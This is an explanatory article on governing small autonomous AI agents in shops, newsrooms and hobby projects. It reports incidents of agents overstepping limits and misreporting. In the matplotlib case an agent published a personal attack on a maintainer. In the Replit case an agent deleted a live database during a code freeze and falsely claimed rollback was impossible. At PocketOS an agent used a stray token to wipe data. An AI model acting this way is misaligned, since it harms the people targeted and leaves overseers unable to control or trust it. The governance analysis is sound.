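# How companies, newsrooms and hobbyists govern the small autonomous AI agents they run

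## What a small agent deployment looks like

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps and acts through tools such as a browser, a database or a publishing system. Companies, news publishers and private individuals use agents to answer customers, change software, set prices and write articles, often without anyone watching each step. Governing an agent means deciding who is responsible for it, limiting what it can access, choosing which of its actions need approval, and dealing with its mistakes. A bank has risk officers and lawyers to do this, but a shop with six employees or one person with a website has to do it alongside other work, and usually relies on a model that another company built and can change.

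### One task from start to finish

An online lamp shop might use an agent to resolve complaints about damaged goods under its returns policy. The agent is built around a large language model, a program that produces text in response to text. When a customer writes that a lamp arrived with a cracked shade, the shop's software sends the model the customer's message, the policy, and a list of tools with a short description of each. The tools can look up an order, check stock, issue a refund, or send an email.

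The model first outputs a short, structured request to look up order 2217. Ordinary software around the model carries out the request and adds the result to the text: one lamp, £48, delivered three days ago. The software then sends the whole text back to the model, which outputs a request for the stock level. There are no lamps left to send as a replacement, so the model outputs a request for a £48 refund. After the payment service confirms the refund, the model outputs a last request, to email the customer about it. The model then writes a closing note with no tool request, and the loop ends. The loop also ends if the software reaches a cap on steps or spending, or if an employee switches the agent off.

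The model can only request that money be moved, and software under the shop's control carries out or refuses each request. An agent's permissions are what it is technically able to read, change, spend or publish. They depend on that software and the accounts and passwords it holds, not on the shop's instructions to the agent. If the instructions forbid refunds above £50 but the payment account allows refunds of any size, the agent has permission to refund £5,000.

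Each step also depends on the result of the one before it. If the lookup had returned another customer's order, the agent would have used the wrong record for the stock check, the refund and the email, and the money would probably have been sent before anyone checked.

### Chatbots and news templates

A chatbot running on the same model would have told the customer how to ask for a refund. Its answer might be wrong, and the customer might rely on it, but it would not move the shop's money. The important difference is whether a system can act, and the label "chatbot" doesn't reliably indicate this because many products sold as chatbots now come with tools.

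The older comparison is with the automated news of the 2010s, when publishers began using templates to produce stories about company earnings, match results and the weather. McClatchy, an American newspaper chain, still uses the technique and describes it in *To our readers*, a notice updated in spring 2025. People write all the phrases and sentences in advance. Editors approve the data sources, set the template's parameters with technologists, and review the results before automatic publication begins. The stories carry a "bot" byline and a note on the data source. At the Miami Herald, a McClatchy paper, a bot distributes updates from the National Hurricane Center.

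A thorough review at the start makes sense for a template because all its sentences are already written, although bad data can still make a story false. An agent writes new sentences on every run and may follow different steps each time, so approving last month's output gives much weaker assurance about tomorrow's. McClatchy's rules reflect this difference. It publishes template stories automatically once editors are satisfied with the template, but editors review AI-generated summaries before publication.

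Some newsroom systems have moved from fixed automation to agents, with editors still approving the output. Videofy, a tool at the Nordic media group Schibsted, turns articles into short news videos. Twipe, which sells software to publishers, classes it as an agent because it selects which stories deserve a video, coordinates several tools and works within a feedback loop. Videofy sends each finished video to editors for approval.

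### Who runs small deployments

The operator is the person or organisation that starts an agent and can stop it. The provider is the company that makes the model or agent product the operator uses. In a small deployment, the operator is one person or team with one or a few agents, and the provider is usually a large AI company with which the operator has no special relationship. "Small" refers to the operator's means. A small deployment can still reach many people, since a one-person website can publish a false statement to anyone who clicks on it.

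Every, a publisher and software maker with about 30 staff, is a real example near the upper end of this range. Its chief executive, Dan Shipper, describes the company's copy-editing agent in Platformer's *The website that created an AI clone of its editor in chief*. Staff with a draft article or landing page tag the agent and ask it to edit the way Kate Lee, the editor in chief, would. The agent opens the Google Doc and enters suggested changes. Each suggestion stays pending until somebody accepts it, which is a useful check that Every did not have to build. Shipper made the agent's prompt, its standing instructions, from 30,000 of Lee's past edits and refined it by testing it on old documents. Any further edits Lee makes after the agent has finished feed back into it. Shipper calls the result imperfect and says that even copy editing, a rules-based job, still can't be fully automated.

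Agents appeal to small operators as a way to do more work with few people. At Every, 12 to 15 people ran six software products and a daily newsletter, which Shipper says was possible because one person can run a whole product with AI. Florent Daudens, who founded an agent platform for journalists, told Aspen Digital that a workflow with the reporter stepping in at the right points "changes what a single person can cover in a week". Both have a stake in the idea, and neither offers a measurement. But if they are even roughly right, the same person at a small operator will often build the agent, run it and check its work.

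Many companies that use AI have no written rules for it. Tilastokeskus, the Finnish statistics office, reported in *Tekoälyteknologioita käytti 55 % yrityksistä vuonna 2026* (2026) that 55% of enterprises used some form of AI in spring 2026, but only 27% had documented any guidance or practices for it. So at most about half of the enterprises using AI had documented anything. The gap appeared in every industry and size class.

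In a company, a small deployment usually handles a routine task with a clear end, as at the lamp shop. Companies often give agents customer messages or software changes to handle, and a few hand over a whole business, as Anthropic did with a small office shop in an experiment called Project Vend. The agent works with the company's money and its customers' data, and its mistakes tend to show up as complaints or odd entries in the accounts.

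Newsroom agents help produce work that the public will see. A harbour town's news site with two journalists, for example, might have an agent that reads the council's new documents every night, drafts a short item on each planning decision and leaves the drafts in the publishing system for the morning editor. Larger organisations run similar trials. Reuters hired its first AI video producer partly to oversee a video-production agent, according to Digiday's *Inside Reuters’ agentic AI video experiment*. At sites such as RuntimeWire, agents do most of the newsroom's work. The Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre in Oxford, has followed publishers in the United States, Canada, Croatia and Italy that use AI systems to research, write, fact-check and manage workflows.

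A hobbyist running an agent has no colleagues to ask. For example, a retired teacher might keep a free web page of country walks that start at bus stops, and use an agent on a home computer to check the timetables each Sunday and correct the page. To save time, the teacher lets the agent use a browser that is also logged in to a personal email account and has a saved bank card. The agent can reach both, though it needs neither to update the page.

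### How many organisations run agents

For newsrooms, the most useful figures come from the *Future Newsrooms Study 2026* (2026) by FT Strategies, the Financial Times's consultancy, and WAN-IFRA, a world association of news publishers. The study surveyed 448 people in newsrooms across 86 countries, most of them editors or executives (Mayhew, 2026, *Cultural resistance hampers use of AI in newsrooms, new global survey finds*). "Fully agentic" use was 4% or lower in every workflow except transcription and translation, where it was 10%. About 380 respondents answered that question, so 4% is about fifteen of them.

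Those shares are per workflow, so the share of newsrooms with at least one agent must be 10% or more, and could be much higher. Respondents also classified their own workflows. Some may have called unattended transcription "fully agentic" although it involves no choice of steps, and an editor at Every could reasonably have called the copy-editing agent "AI-assisted". Arc XP, which sells publishing software, sponsored the study, but a software seller would hope for higher numbers, so the sponsorship is little reason to doubt these low ones. FT Strategies and WAN-IFRA found the slowest adoption in work that carries direct publication risk, such as drafting and image generation. They also found that 34% of newsrooms had no dedicated AI lead, and that in another 23% executives outside the newsroom were responsible for AI.

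The business figures are higher and harder to interpret. In *The state of AI in 2026*, a survey by the consultancy McKinsey, Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui (2026) report that 40% of respondents from organisations with more than $1 billion in annual revenue were scaling AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. Among smaller organisations the share stayed at 22%, but that group includes everything up to $1 billion in revenue, so little can be inferred about a small shop. Surveys by companies that sell AI services can produce much higher figures. In research by the services firm Genpact, reported in EconoTimes' *Genpact Survey Finds AI Use Far Exceeds Financial Tracking* (2026), 79% of respondents had agents in production, but only 20% said their organisations used them broadly and consistently. An organisation can count towards the 79% even if only one department is trying an agent on one task.

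Headline figures in official statistics cover AI of any kind, so they are useful mainly as an upper limit on how many businesses run agents. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) puts AI adoption at roughly 18% of businesses, based on about 117,000 responses to a US Census Bureau survey with a response rate of around 10%. Two-thirds of the adopters used AI solely to augment tasks that people do. The Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that the share moved between 17% and 20% from December 2025 to early May 2026. If these answers are right, no more than about a fifth of American employers ran agents that spring, and probably far fewer did.

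Other surveys would put the ceiling elsewhere. In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia and found that 69% of firms used AI. For Britain alone, the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026* (2026) is based on 3,503 telephone interviews. Ingham (2026), in *Nearly half of real estate businesses now use AI, government survey finds*, gives its main result as a rise from 16% to 32% in a year. The Federal Reserve (2026) compared American estimates from late 2025 and found that they ranged from 18% to 78%. The low figure counts each firm once, and the high one weights firms by how many people they employ. Weighting explains only part of the gap, because when Bonney and colleagues weighted their own data by employment, the figure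 rose from 18% to 32%, according to the paper's abstract. The rest presumably comes from who answers and how the question is worded.

None of this data covers hobbyists. The Census Bureau's survey excludes individuals and businesses without employees. It may also miss agents inside firms, since Bonney and colleagues found workers using AI in some businesses that had not formally adopted it. For now, the data give only a rough upper limit on the number of small agents run by American employers and a rough lower limit for newsrooms.

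### Four questions for every operator

Whatever the setting, an operator has to answer four questions:

1. Who is accountable for what the agent does?
2. What may the agent touch?
3. Who approves its actions?
4. What happens after an error?

Suppose the harbour town's agent confuses two planning applications and drafts an item saying that the council has approved a nightclub beside a school. If the agent can only save drafts, the morning editor has a chance to catch the mistake. If it can publish, the item is live by two in the morning, and the outcome depends on whether anyone is assigned to check overnight, whether the site can restore the previous version, and whether readers who saw the item will see a correction. Someone also has to take the nightclub owner's call. These arrangements depend on one another. An editor who must approve forty drafts before breakfast will approve some of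 them unread, even if that editor is the person accountable for mistakes.

Every's example shows that one operator may need different answers for different kinds of work. Shipper told Platformer that writing under a person's name has to express that person's own thinking, no matter who or what typed the words. Every is more relaxed about AI-written passages in long informational guides, and often lists the AI as a co-writer. Readers can learn from that credit how Every made the guide, but not which person will correct it.

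Operators can also answer all four questions without noticing. *FAccT-Checked* (Sorrentino, Barbini and Gatica-Perez, 2026), a review of 209 works on AI in journalism and related fields, divides editorial authority into the right to decide what gets published, recognition as a legitimate source of knowledge, and responsibility for the outcome. It argues that editorial judgment moves to language models through habit and workflow, without anyone explicitly deciding on a policy, while responsibility becomes harder to locate. This is an interpretation of the literature, and the paper acknowledges that other reviewers might organise it differently. The retired teacher's case shows the same pattern. The agent may use whatever the browser is logged in to, because nobody chose otherwise. Nobody approves its edits, so an error stays on the page until a walker misses the last bus and complains.

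## Who answers for what an agent does

An agent's accountable owner is the named person who must explain what it does, correct its mistakes and bear the consequences. For example, if the retired teacher's name is on the page of country walks, a walker who misses the last bus because of an error there at least knows whom to write to. The teacher can compare the page with the timetable, correct it and switch the agent off, and will probably check more carefully from then on.

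Naming someone responsible for an agent lets people know where to complain, but that person also needs enough knowledge to explain the agent's actions, the power to stop it, and something to lose if it goes wrong. Suppose the lamp shop's agent starts refunding customers twice. An owner who can't find out what the agent looked up before each refund can apologise but can't say whether the fault will return. If only an outside contractor has the password to the payment account, the employee nominally in charge can't stop the refunds until the contractor answers the phone. And a contractor who has already been paid has little reason to look for double refunds that no customer will report.

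### The attack on a matplotlib maintainer

In February 2026 an agent with no known owner publicly attacked Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer programmer who helps maintain matplotlib, a free Python charting library with about 130 million downloads a month. For six days he had nobody to complain to. He told the story in four blog posts, starting with *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*.

The affair began when Shambaugh found a small way to speed up matplotlib. He wrote in his second post that describing and measuring the improvement took longer than making the change would have, but he left it open as a "good first issue", a task the project sets aside for newcomers learning to contribute. An account named crabby-rathbun then submitted the change on GitHub, where matplotlib's volunteers review code. In a blog post about the affair, the programmer Willison (2026) noted the crab, shrimp and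 lobster emoji on the account's profile, which suggested that it was using OpenClaw, free software for running an agent on one's own computer. The agent went by the name MJ Rathbun.

Shambaugh closed the request with a note that the task was for human contributors. Matplotlib also requires a person who understands any new code to vouch for it. Rathbun's *Two Hours of War* (2026), the agent's log, records what followed. The agent searched Shambaugh's past work, found at least seven accepted speed improvements, and contrasted one of them, a 25% gain, with its own rejected 36% gain. It published a post of about 1,100 words on its website and linked to it in a comment under the closed request, which it deleted and reposted to fix the link's format. All this took about two hours from when it submitted the code. The log lists "Fight back" among its lessons, and its next steps include documenting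 future incidents "to build a case for AI contributor rights".

In the attack, the agent described Shambaugh as insecure, threatened by AI and protective of a "little fiefdom". According to Shambaugh, it had searched the wider internet for personal information about him. It also presented invented details as fact.

The agent later apologised under the closed request and in a new post, but it left the attack online and kept submitting code to other projects. About a quarter of the comments Shambaugh saw took the agent's side, usually where someone had linked directly to its post. The maintainers decided that the speedup was too fragile and varied too much between machines to be worth accepting from anyone.

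Shambaugh thought he had been unusually well prepared. He recognised an agent's work at once, so he didn't have to wonder whether an obsessive stranger meant him physical harm. He had already removed his personal details from data brokers, and he had time to write a public reply the same day. Most people in his place would have had none of these advantages, and they would still have had no one to ask for a retraction.

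### The operator's part

Shambaugh asked whoever ran the agent to contact him, anonymously if they preferred. He thought the person who deploys an agent is in theory responsible for it, but he saw no way to find out whose computer this one was running on. The operator came forward anonymously in mid-February, according to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*.

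In his fourth post, Shambaugh quoted the operator, who described the project as a kind of social experiment. The operator said they had told the agent to find and fix bugs in scientific software, submit the fixes, and set its own reminders for almost everything. They had also told it to blog often, so that they could read about its work instead of getting messages. When the agent did report a maintainer's comment, the operator usually replied, "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the attack or reviewing it before publication. After complaints arrived, they told the agent only that it "should act more professional".

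Using the blog to supervise the agent meant that the operator could learn what it had written no sooner than the public did.

OpenClaw agents take their personality from a text file called SOUL.md, which the operator and the agent can both edit. This agent's file described it as "a scientific programming God!" Its instructions were not to stand down when it was right, to call things out and to champion free speech. The only firm limits were not to be an asshole and not to leak private information, followed by "Everything else is fair game." Shambaugh was struck by how tame the file was. It contained no jailbreak, which is trick text used to get around a model's safety training.

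The operator could have shut the agent down at any moment but lacked almost everything else an accountable owner needs. They left it running for six days after the attack and didn't explain why. They said they didn't know why it had written the post, or when the lines about standing down and free speech had entered the file. Staying anonymous spared them most of the consequences. Shambaugh had clues to the operator's location and background, but he kept them to himself because he didn't want a witch hunt. He asked the operator to turn the agent off, and its GitHub account became inactive.

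### How far the agent acted alone

Nobody has established whether the operator was more involved in the attack than they admitted. Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent wrote and published it without instruction or approval, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that a person pretending to be an agent wrote it themselves or by prompting an ordinary chatbot.

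Shambaugh's best evidence for autonomy is the account's activity on GitHub. His third post charts 59 continuous hours of activity, from Tuesday evening to Friday morning, with actions at regular intervals day and night. The attack came eight hours in. The research and the long posts also appeared faster than a person could have produced them by hand. This makes it hard to believe that no agent was involved. It is much weaker evidence that the agent had no instructions, because a message from the operator in the seventh hour would not have appeared on GitHub.

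The rest depends largely on the operator's word. The statement is anonymous, Shambaugh could not verify it, and the operator had a reason to play down their role. The version he reproduces includes the words "I did tell it what to say", but the sentences around them are denials and the operator almost certainly left out a "not". In the operator's favour, the agent apologised and attacked nobody else, which would be odd if someone had set out to cause trouble. Within two hours of the story spreading, somebody created a cryptocurrency named after the agent. That gave a possible motive, but Shambaugh thought outsiders were more likely to have created it.

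He also left open who wrote the combative lines in SOUL.md. The agent could have added some, since OpenClaw's default file invites it to. But the free-speech line misspells "amendment", which looks more like a person's mistake. Shambaugh's best guess is that the operator wrote several lines, the agent changed others, and nobody monitored the result closely.

Whether the operator ordered the attack or failed to notice it affects how badly one should think of them, because the first would have been deliberate harassment and the second carelessness. It matters less for who should answer for the agent. Even if the statement is true, the operator gave the agent a public blog that nobody checked and told it to reply to people without asking. If the statement is false, the operator was even more closely involved.

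### Who signs the work of AI-run publications

Publishers who use agents at least have a customary place for the owner's name, the byline. Readers traditionally learn from it both who wrote a story and who will defend it, but when an AI system writes the story, one name can no longer identify both.

Ryan Merket, who founded the technology news site RuntimeWire, puts his name on every story his agents produce. He usually reads them before publication, Kate Knibbs reported in WIRED, but if the agents judge that a story carries little legal risk, the AI editor publishes it and Merket reads it afterwards. MindStudio, a company whose blog covers AI models and tools, argues in its *Editorial Standards* (2026) that putting a person's name on an article they didn't write would mislead readers about how it was made, so its AI-written posts carry no personal byline. The standards page instead names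 Luis Chavez-Mattos, the director of product, as the editor responsible for everything on the blog, and links to his social media accounts so that readers can check he exists.

MindStudio's arrangement is more honest about authorship, but Merket's is easier for a reader with a complaint to use because the name is on the story. Readers can't tell from either arrangement whether the named person read the story before it was published.

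Merket can explain how the system works. *How I Built RuntimeWire* (Merket, 2026) describes how he wrote the software and tuned its AI assignment editor himself. Individual stories are harder to explain because the site has published nearly 2,000 since May, or roughly twenty a day. He can also stop or remove any story, and he told WIRED that he had withdrawn accurate scoops about start-ups because the companies asked, as a favour from one founder to another. Having a name on the stories exposes an owner to pressure from the people in them as well as from readers. Merket had counted three corrections by August, which could mean that the stories are accurate or that few people check them.

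At MindStudio, a person must approve each batch of posts before publication, after AI models have drafted, criticised and rewritten them. The standards don't name Chavez-Mattos as the approver or specify how closely anyone reads a batch. He has authority over whether to publish, and as an employee he presumably has a job and a reputation to lose. This all comes from the company's own description, so there is no independent evidence of how the process works when a post goes badly wrong.

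The Dissent, an AI news site covering San Francisco, New York and Chicago, publishes stories under the names of invented reporters. In July 2026 Robert Briseño, a spokesman for the city of Vallejo, emailed one of them, Devon Park, about an error in a story on graffiti removal. Park replied the same day that the story was fixed, asked about the programme's funding and offered to get on a call. Mission Local reported that Briseño learned Park was an AI agent only when the site's creator, Dakota Carrasco, later wrote to him.

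The correction worked, and Briseño didn't seem to mind. But if Park had refused, Briseño would have been arguing with a program he believed was a journalist, and he wouldn't have known to ask for Carrasco. Carrasco gives interviews, the site openly calls itself an AI newsroom, and readers can follow how its agents put a story together. He built the system and can turn it off. He also works at the investment firm BlackRock, has no background in journalism, and runs the site alone in 10 to 15 spare hours a week. Because his name isn't on the stories, the embarrassment of a mistake falls first on a fictional person.

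Invented reporters do more damage when the operator hides that they are invented. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, received an interview request from a "Michael Chen" that seemed slightly off. According to Tom's Hardware's *News site linked to OpenAI super PAC sent bots posing as journalists*, Chen was made up, and an outside researcher had to run the email through an AI detector to help establish that.

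Forkast, a site about the business of AI agents, holds its software accountable for errors. Under its *AI Use Policy*, accountability falls on the "beat-mind" that wrote the faulty story and the "editor-mind" that approved it. But an AI editor has no salary or professional standing to lose. Under the site's *Corrections Policy*, the editor-mind reviews the process after a pattern of errors and may add checks or reassign beats, but the policy sets no consequences for any person.

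Forkast, by contrast, says on its About page that the human team at Ethoswarm, its parent company, "answers for what Forkast publishes". The team builds the platform, so it can presumably switch it off. But Forkast's *Ethics Policy* reserves every editorial decision for the editor-mind, so the team answers for stories it has promised to stay out of. The policy also denies editorial influence to the founder, whom it identifies only as "Randy | CryptoSlam".

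Joseph, Forkast's managing editor, handles serious complaints, such as one from someone whose reputation a story has damaged. Forkast's *Masthead* does not make clear whether he is human. It lists eleven AI editors and reporters besides him, and the site advertises "12 minds reporting", which suggests that he is the twelfth.

### When the owner is a scapegoat

Naming a human owner can also be unfair to that person. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for people who take the blame for automated systems they barely controlled. The person nearest the system shields it from blame, as a car's crumple zone shields the driver from the force of a crash. One of Elish's cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. The autopilot had disconnected and left a confusing situation to pilots who had little practice flying by hand at that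 altitude. Blaming only the pilots draws attention away from the design and training that put them in that position.

The harbour town's morning editor could end up in the same position. The publisher chose the agent and set its output at forty drafts a night, and the provider may have changed the model last week, but if a false item gets through, the editor's name goes on the apology. The publisher can then replace the editor and feel it has dealt with the problem, even though the next editor will get the same number of drafts.

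The agent MJ Rathbun made a version of this argument on its operator's behalf. In a comment that Shambaugh reproduced, it argued that a boss can retrain or dismiss a subordinate, whereas an operator can do little to an agent "beyond adding a system prompt note". But the operator could have taken away the agent's access to the blog, required approval for each post or shut the agent down. The agent also offered as mitigation that its operator had urged restraint only after the attack. If anything, that counts against the operator, who could have done so earlier.

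Shambaugh argues for named owners because people behave better when others can identify them and think less of them for behaving badly. An anonymous operator escapes both. He pointed to Ars Technica, which retracted an article about the affair because it contained quotes invented by AI. The reporter apologised, and more than 1,300 commenters knew whom to blame. The conduct of MJ Rathbun's operator also supports his argument. They ran the agent on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts, which protected their personal data, but took no comparable trouble to protect the maintainers it would be writing to. They also switched between models from several companies, so no single provider could see everything the agent was doing.

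The threat of discipline works best where somebody can carry it out. Actuarial Review's *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution* supposes that actuaries would quickly identify and punish a colleague whose agents wrote the magazine's articles or completed the profession's exams. Matplotlib's volunteers could close a request, but they couldn't discipline whoever ran an anonymous account. Shambaugh wants rules that make agents identifiable and tie them to their operators. The EU's AI Act requires providers to tell people they are dealing with an AI system, but Shambaugh already knew that and still couldn't find the operator. The operator's name need not be public. If GitHub had held a verified name, Shambaugh would have had somewhere to send a complaint without exposing the operator to a mob.

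Elish's warning applies poorly to hobbyists and founders like Merket, who choose the agent, its permissions and its workload themselves, but much better to employees. A publisher that makes the morning editor the accountable owner should also let that editor cut the forty drafts to ten, or turn the agent off for the night, without asking anyone first.

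## Limiting what an agent can touch

An off switch is little use if the damage takes nine seconds, as it did at one company in April 2026. The operator has to decide beforehand what the agent can reach, and can restrict it with instructions or enforced limits. An instruction, such as "do not change the database", is only text that the model reads. An enforced limit works through the agent's permissions. If the agent's login has no right to change the database, the database rejects any command to do so, whatever the model outputs.

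Instructions are easy to write, and models usually follow them. Instructions can also cover things that access controls can't, like the tone of an email. But a model may misread the situation when it applies them. An agent told never to touch the live database can still delete it after mistaking it for a test copy. An enforced limit would prevent that deletion, unless the operator has set it wrongly or the software has a bug.

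### Replit and the code freeze

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, an investor who runs the software-business community SaaStr, was using Replit to build a front end for a database of business contacts. Replit users describe the software they want, and an agent writes it. According to TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding*, Lemkin complained on 17 July, the eighth day, that the agent kept covering up bugs with fake data and fake reports. The next day he announced that it had deleted the live database.

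Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody changes the software. Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* quotes one instruction as "NO MORE CHANGES without explicit permission". His company, SaaStr, says in *Replit's New Release Address Most of the Challenges We Hit Vibe Coding* that it gave eleven warnings in capitals. He never published the full sequence of prompts, so outsiders can't check whether a later message made the instruction less clear.

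The freeze existed only as an instruction in the conversation. At the time, Replit used a single database for both development and live data, and the agent's ordinary work required permission to change it. SaaStr says that Replit offered no way to enforce a freeze. The agent later wrote that it had "panicked" when its queries came back empty. The empty results may well have been the trigger, but a model's explanation of its actions is also generated text and only weak evidence of their cause.

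The deletion removed records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies. The agent then falsely told Lemkin that it had destroyed all versions of the database and that rolling back to an earlier state was impossible. Two months earlier, Replit (2025) had announced a tool for going back through a project's history, and The Stack's *Vibe coding CEO deletes production database* points out that the quick-start guide described a rollback that included database changes. Lemkin got the data back. Fortune reported that he recovered it manually, while a Fast Company article quoted in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* credits Replit with the recovery.

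SaaStr says the false report nearly prevented the recovery. Lemkin told Fortune that he would have challenged the report if he had known what he later learned. An operator in his position should check the platform's backup page or ask its support staff before accepting an agent's account of what is lost.

Lemkin blamed Replit, asking how anyone could use a tool in production if it "ignores all orders and deletes your database". His company was less sure whether it shared the blame, writing "Our fault?" and explaining that it had never imagined the two databases were one. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and said the agent had lacked access to the right internal documents. The Stack had little sympathy for Lemkin. It thought he should have read the manual and that "production" was a grand word for a quickly built pet project. Reading the manual would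 have spared him the worry about recovering the data, but it wouldn't have made the freeze work.

Within days Masad announced separate development and live databases, better restore functions, and a planning mode that lets users talk to the agent without risking their code. SaaStr welcomed the changes but doubted that the planning mode would enforce a freeze. According to Replit's *Development and production databases*, the agent can now read live data through a read-only copy and can't change it. Replit didn't shut down shared databases left over from its older system until June 2026.

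### PocketOS and the stray token

PocketOS is a small company that makes software that car rental firms use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. On 24 April 2026, the AI coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, took nine seconds to delete the company's live database and the backups stored with it. The founder, Crane, described the incident a day later in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

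Nobody had asked the agent to delete anything. It was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a test version of the system, when it found that some credentials didn't match. Cursor and PocketOS had both given it instructions, including one never to guess. The rule against destructive actions that it later quoted to Crane was about commands for git, the software that tracks versions of code, and deleting a database isn't a git command. Any programmer would have understood that the rule was meant more broadly, but a written rule covers only the cases its author thought of.

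To fix the mismatch, the agent looked for an API token, a long password that one program presents to another. It found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains at Railway, the company that hosts its systems, but the token also let its holder delete storage volumes (virtual disks). The agent sent a single delete command, and Railway's software carried it out without asking for confirmation. Railway kept the volume's backups in the same volume, so the command deleted them too.

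Afterwards the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment, which Crane calls a confession. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database"* advised treating such details skeptically, because some came from the chatbot.

On Saturday morning people arrived to collect rental cars from firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane restored the newest backup PocketOS could find, which was three months old, and spent the day helping the firms rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. The outage lasted more than 30 hours, according to Euronews' *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds* (2026). Railway then recovered the data, apparently in full. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* reproduces Crane's relieved message of 27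 April.

Crane blamed Cursor for a safeguard that failed and Railway for an architecture that let one command erase everything. He wrote that PocketOS would never have stored the token if it had known what the token could do. Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, first replied that the deletion "1000% shouldn't be possible". In a fuller answer (Abdelwahab, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*), Railway acknowledged that its API deleted volumes at once, while the same action on its website had a 48-hour delay. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic. Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Wipe your own code now with agentic AI* partly blames a decision to give the agent access to the live system, but by Crane's account PocketOS never made that decision and had left the token where the agent could find it.

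Crane and Railway disagree about whether a narrower token was available. Crane wrote that every Railway token was in effect all-powerful. Abdelwahab replied that PocketOS's token had the widest of several scopes, and that users could confine a token to one workspace, project or environment. He conceded that Railway's set-up process made the widest scope the easiest to choose. He is presumably right about his own product, but Crane's demand for tokens limited by type of action still stands. The scopes Abdelwahab lists restrict where a token works, and he mentions none that allows only domain changes. If PocketOS needed the token for its live website, even a narrower one might have been able to delete the live volume.

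Railway now delays all deletions through the API by 48 hours, including deletions of backups, and has promised to make the choice of token clearer. Some customers were still asking for narrower keys in replies to sungkhum's *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?* on Railway's forum. Railway also encourages agents to use its own connector, which has a fixed set of tools and short-lived tokens for the projects that the user selects. An agent with the connector could still find an old token in a file, much as PocketOS's agent did, and bypass the connector, so Abdelwahab's claim that with these tools "it's not possible for an agent to go rogue" is too strong.

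### The main limits and their costs

The most basic precaution is to give each agent its own account or key, with only the rights its task needs. The retired teacher could set up a browser profile logged in only to the walks website, which would keep the agent out of the email account and away from the bank card. Ellipsis, a company that sells coding agents, advertises a stricter version in which agents never hold a developer's identity and cannot change the rules they work under. Separate accounts also make it easier to see which changes the agent made. They take time to set up, and the operator has to store and renew every extra key, so a busy person is tempted to use one broad key everywhere. As in the MJ Rathbun affair, separate accounts also mainly protect the operator and do little for the people the agent writes to.

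Many agents only need to look things up. Read-only access prevents them from deleting or corrupting records, but someone else then has to make every change. It does little for privacy, because an agent that can read a customer's address may be able to email it to somebody else. If the database itself refuses changes from the agent's account, a bug in the agent product can't let them through. Crane cites a case from December 2025 in which a Cursor user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING" and the agent acknowledged the message, then ran more commands. A Cursor employee admitted there was a critical bug in how Plan Mode was enforced. Cursor markets that mode as restricting the agent to reading until the user approves.

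If an agent has to change things, the operator can give it a test copy to work on. Mistakes then do little harm, but someone has to move the finished work to the live system. Thom, in *Building Production-ready Apps with Automated Database Migrations on Replit*, acknowledges that changes were simpler when Replit used one database. The transfer can also destroy live data, because publishing an app on Replit applies the agent's changes in the test database's structure to the live one. Replit warns about changes that could remove data and waits for approval, but if the user doesn't confirm that a column was only renamed, the data in it is lost.

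The copy also has to be separate from the original files. In September 2026 Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, deleted about 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds (Fadilpašić, 2026, *'I broke something'*). The user had told it to change only a test copy. According to Cross (2026), in *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes*, the agent misread where the test copy ended because of a Windows directory junction, which makes one folder lead to another.

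Spending caps can limit the cost of running an agent or the money it moves. AI Pulse, a hobbyist news site, repeats a second-hand story, short on detail, about two agents that kept sending each other requests for 11 days and ran up a $47,000 bill before anyone noticed. A cap of $50 a day would have held the bill to $550. The cap has to stop the agent, since a warning is useless if nobody reads it. Replit caps storage for development databases this way, so users can't exceed their allowance and never pay for extra. But a cap can also block legitimate spending on a busy day. If the lamp shop limited refunds to £300 a day, a lorryload of broken lamps would leave honest customers waiting.

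Time limits stop an agent that is stuck in a loop or has strayed from its task. They can also interrupt useful work, for instance after the lamp shop's agent has sent a refund but before it has told the customer. They don't prevent quick mistakes, because any limit long enough for Claude Code to do useful work would have been long enough for it to delete those 48,000 files.

Backups that an agent can't delete can make its mistakes much less serious, though they don't prevent them. In November 2026 William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to renumber some pages, and it deleted his syllabus and a year of lecture notes. He recovered them through Dropbox, as Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* reports. Cross attributes the rescue to Dropbox's version history, which Claude couldn't reach.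 An outside copy takes up storage space, misses whatever changed after the last save, and is one more set of private data to protect. Somebody also has to test it now and then by restoring from it.

### Which limits would have helped PocketOS

| Limit | Likely effect on the deletion |
|---|---|
| Separate credentials | Would have stopped it, if the agent had no way to read the file with the domain token |
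| Read-only access to live systems | Would have stopped it, if the restriction covered every key within the agent's reach |
| Separate test copy | Would have stopped it, if no key in the test environment worked on the live system |
| Spending cap | None, because deleting a volume costs nothing |
| Time limit | None, because the deletion took nine seconds |
| Backup out of reach | Would only have shortened the outage |
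| 48-hour delay on deletions | Would only have shortened the outage, perhaps to less than an hour |

PocketOS had a test environment, but it gave no protection because the agent could open a file containing a token that worked on the live system. A read-only login for the agent would have failed for the same reason. Operators checking an agent's permissions therefore need to search the computer it runs on for other people's keys, as well as check the account they made for it.

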